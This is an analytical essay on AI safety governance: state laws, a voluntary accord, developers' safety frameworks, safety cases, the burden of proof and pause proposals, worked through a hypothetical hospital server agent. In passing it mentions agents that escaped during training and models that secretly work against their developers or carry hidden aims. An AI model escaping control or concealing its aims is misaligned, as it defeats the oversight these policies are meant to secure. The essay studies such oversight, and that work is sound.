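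California's law mainly requires openness. A large developer has to publish its safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. A company that publishes lenient rules and follows them is unlikely to face action from the attorney general, so the law depends on outsiders to read the framework and object if its rules are too lenient. This is a form of community review, although the outsiders get no access to the model.

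New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law instead follows California's approach of published frameworks and incident reports. The original ban would at least have let courts rule on whether a model was too risky to deploy, though judges would have had to work out for themselves what risk is unreasonable.

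Auditors could make these promises harder to ignore. California adopted measures on AI auditors in September 2026, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Annual audits work better for checking a company's procedures than its models, because a company that replaced models as quickly as OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra would release four or five between audits.

The server agent would probably fall outside the most serious category in any of these laws. To satisfy both California's law and the European code, OpenAI defines a severe harm as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A leak of patient records might well fall below that threshold, in which case the hospital group would have to rely on its contract and ordinary health-privacy law.

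### The White House Accord

President Trump and six AI companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it is one page long and entirely voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although it is also described as "morally binding".

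Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both say they had complied, even if their auditors ran very different tests. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also intend to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

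The Accord treats safety largely as a question of whether controls work. That would be a sensible way to audit the server agent's permission gate, but finding that every control works would not show that the agent is aligned or that the company chose the right controls.

### What the companies promise

Companies' own policies once went further than the law. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the leading developers' policies and found that they set conditions for halting both development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. The companies could also revise these policies.

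In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy relies on published risk reports, like those that METR reviewed, and on plans for future safety work. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for this is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But it also makes the promise weakest when competitors are closest, which is probably when staff are most tempted to cut corners.

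The earlier policy also called for something close to a safety case for alignment. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the policy's requirement for "an affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic itself would have judged what was acceptable, with its board and a trust involved in high-risk cases.

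Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework asks for a safety case before general release once a model reaches a critical capability level, a point at which the company thinks the model could do severe harm without further safeguards. Committees inside Google decide whether the case is adequate. The framework doesn't require a proof, and the company's published case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on tests of stealth and situational awareness.

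OpenAI has changed its rules the most since the summer. In September 2026 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage at which its agents had escaped. Under these guidelines, a frontier training run should have a safety case before it starts. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the case, and each should be able to veto the run. Those in charge of the run would be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews.

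Giving everyone a veto is a strict rule. Suppose three managers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw. Together they would stop 87.5% of dangerous runs, compared with 50% for one manager. If each also wrongly vetoes 10% of safe runs, they would block about 27% of safe runs. In practice, managers at the same company read the same document and face the same launch date, so their judgements would be less independent and a second or third veto would add less.

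OpenAI does not claim to have reached the standard it describes. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as saying it treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star", because the complexity of each new generation makes it hard to be as rigorous as aviation or nuclear power. Those guidelines did not cover deployment, but by 18 November OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. As a model gains access to more systems, the case for its safety depends more on its alignment, which requires stronger evidence that is also harder to get.

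OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approach or cross the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI says it is applying tougher safeguards than before, which may well be true. But a developer that rewrites a standard just as its product reaches it should publish a comparison of the old and new versions, so that outsiders can see whether any requirement got weaker.

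### Safety cases under time pressure

Ryan Greenblatt, who believes safety cases harm people's thinking, argued in January 2025 that companies were unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrived within a few years. Such a case is a thorough, auditable argument that a system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. He thought some of the technical problems, such as ruling out that a capable model is secretly working against its developers, might take longer to solve than the companies had. He also didn't expect a company that couldn't make such a case to slow down for long on its own if rivals were close behind.

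Nearly two years later, his prediction about safety cases looks right. OpenAI still regards rigorous safety cases as an aspiration. Outside reviewers found important gaps in the arguments that Google DeepMind and Anthropic published. No developer appears to have published anything close to a high-assurance case for its most capable model.

The companies have been willing to delay training and withhold a model. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it sought "more evidence of alignment", as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI said the stricter security standards had caused significant costs and delays to its research. It later paused training again and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic has delayed its next training run.

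Some of this is hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is ready. The post accepts that a delay happened, because the company had disclosed one in its filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But it notes that Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

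The same post offers evidence of a longer delay. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. That is a real sacrifice in this industry, but Greenblatt doubted that companies would stop until they had a convincing argument, and none has done that. They have stopped for weeks or months, improved their safeguards and continued with a less demanding argument.

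Time pressure also affects the quality of the evidence companies produce. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. METR's most thorough study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra sooner than that. A law that set a minimum period for outside testing could help more than one that only required a safety case, because every company would lose the same amount of time.

### Who has to prove what

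When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the server agent has completed 205,000 tasks without a severe action, which is far too few to show whether it meets the limit. The hospital group must turn the agent down if the developer has to show that it meets the limit, but may install it if critics have to show that it doesn't. With evidence this weak, the burden of proof matters more than the wording of the standard.

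Most people who have proposed rules would put the burden of proof on the developer. NTIA quotes three campaign groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, as saying that "companies should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful". By "prove", these groups mean something closer to what a drug company has to show about a drug than to a mathematical proof. OpenAI now wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and years ago it told NTIA that it supported licences for the most capable models.

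The best reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that it controls the evidence, including the weights, the training records and the failed tests. If critics had to prove danger, a developer could improve its chances of approval by revealing less. When the developer has the burden, missing evidence counts against it, so it has a reason to run the tests and show reviewers the results.

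However, one group that NTIA cites warned that licensing could delay even the correction of errors in products already on sale. If the server agent had a security hole, the hospital group would not want to wait three months for a new safety case before closing it. A sensible rule would let the developer make changes that only remove permissions from the agent, such as blocking a command, but require new evidence before any change that adds permissions.

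A standard may also be too strict for any developer to meet. If a regulator asked for 30 million independent tests of every new version of the server agent, no version would reach a hospital before the next one replaced it. Such a rule would amount to a ban, and its supporters should make the case for a ban.

Amodei's proposed law would give the state a larger role than OpenAI's plan would. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five parts. Frontier companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security when they began training a new model, when they began using it internally, and when they released it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Outside evaluators would work inside every company. A much more capable model could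 not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Finally, regulators would stop companies from passing certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

These parts put the burden of proof on different parties. A regulator that wants to block a release because its risk is unacceptable might have to show that the risk exists. A company that reaches a capability threshold would have to show that its safety had improved. The second rule is stricter when evidence is scarce, and evidence about alignment is likely to stay scarce for some time. Amodei does not suggest where the thresholds should be.

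OpenAI's plan has a similar gap. Its executives propose that companies agree on limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the executives don't say where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. At the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model does. That is easier to test than alignment, but a model that is easy to monitor can still misbehave.

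Hibbard complained in 2003 that the guidelines for Friendly AI gave no rigorous standard for words such as "good". The word "acceptable" has a similar problem in these proposals. Until somebody defines it with a number or a clear test, placing the burden on developers means they have to satisfy whoever is in charge.

### Refusing to build until the standard can be met

Yudkowsky and Soares take the strictest position on missing evidence. They want an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence, because they don't think anyone will get a second attempt. Cohen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but only for highly capable agents that plan far ahead, because a test of such an agent may be either safe or informative but not both. Their rule might allow the server agent if each task lasts about ten minutes and the agent has no goals beyond the current task. The notes it keeps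 between tasks would deserve a close look, because they could let it pursue a plan for months.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would want American developers to resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

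Even this strict view therefore makes an exception for rivals. Lifland would stop to get an agreement, but would accept weaker evidence if no agreement was possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes that developers can build AI safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. That seems fair, because Amodei's position requires that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small, and nobody has yet produced a safety case showing that they can.

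### Matching the standard to the harm

Most engineers would set a stricter standard for a more dangerous system, as aviation does with its software levels. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability.

A simple version keeps the expected loss constant. If one severe action by the server agent would cost $20 million, the group's limit of 0.1 such actions a year allows an expected loss of $2 million a year. For a system whose worst failure would cost $20 billion, the same expected loss allows only one failure in 10,000 years. At a million tasks a year, that is one failure in ten billion tasks, and by the rule of three the developer would need 30 billion tests without a failure to show it.

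This seems the fairest of the rules, since it lets people use low-risk systems without years of delay. It requires more evidence for more dangerous systems, and its weakness is that tests are least able to supply that evidence for the most dangerous ones. For those systems it would have the same effect as Lifland's pause, unless the developer could limit the harm another way, such as with a gate simple enough to prove correct. In practice, companies tend to add safeguards as models become more capable, without showing that the expected loss stays the same.

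### Comparing a system with its rivals

A more lenient rule accepts a system if it adds little to the risk that rivals already create. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows a limited form of this. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It promises first to confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective.

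The argument is fairly good for misuse, because criminals who can already get a dangerous recipe from one company's model gain little from a second model that offers the same recipe. It is much weaker for misalignment, because a second model with hidden aims adds its own chance of disaster to that of the first.

Small additions also accumulate. Suppose each developer may release a model if it adds no more than a tenth to the existing risk, and the next developer counts the higher risk as the new baseline. After 25 such releases, the risk could be nearly eleven times what it was at the start, even though every developer had followed the rule. A fixed baseline shared by all developers would prevent this.

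For the server agent, the right comparison depends on what the hospital group would otherwise do. If the group is about to install a rival's agent that takes a severe action once in a million tasks, an agent that does so once in five million is a clear improvement. If the group would otherwise keep its human administrators, the rival's poor record is irrelevant, and the new agent still takes severe actions twice as often as the target allows.

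### Counting the cost of delay

Delay can harm people too. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he worries that authoritarian governments would gain from a delay. Even so, he concludes that companies should slow down. A six-week delay postpones benefits by about six weeks, but some disasters would be permanent, so a large possible benefit is not by itself a reason to hurry.

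In the hospital, people can compare the two harms more directly. Suppose intruders cause one severe breach every four years under the existing arrangement, or 0.25 a year, because updates arrive late. If the agent installed updates promptly, intruders would cause one every ten years, or 0.1 a year. An agent that just meets the target would add 0.1 severe events a year of its own, for a total of 0.2. An unsafe agent that takes one severe action per million tasks would add 1 a year, for a total of 1.1.

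Installing a safe agent therefore prevents 0.05 severe events a year, and installing an unsafe one adds 0.85. If q is the probability that the agent is unsafe, the group breaks even when

0.05 × (1 − q) = 0.85 × q,

which gives q ≈ 5.6%. The group should wait if it thinks the agent is more likely than that to be unsafe. If its existing arrangement led to a breach every two years instead, the break-even point would rise to about 33%. A hospital with badly neglected computers thus has a good reason to accept weaker evidence, though it might do better to hire more administrators first.

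The calculation assumes that the severe events are equally bad and that the group can survive them. It gives little guidance about a system that could do irreversible harm to everyone, since nobody could average that loss over many years or learn from it. It also ignores the possibility that another six months of testing would settle whether the agent is safe. If such tests were cheap and likely to be informative, waiting could be worthwhile even if q were below 5.6%.

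The hospital group could also set the permission gate so that the agent maintains only office computers with no route to patient records. If the engineers could show that this separation was reliable, the agent couldn't take a severe action there, and the group would gain some of the benefit while it gathered evidence about the remaining tasks. Developers of frontier models can sometimes restrict a model in a similar way, by withholding tools or limiting who may use it. This is harder for them because the model's most dangerous abilities are often the ones customers want.
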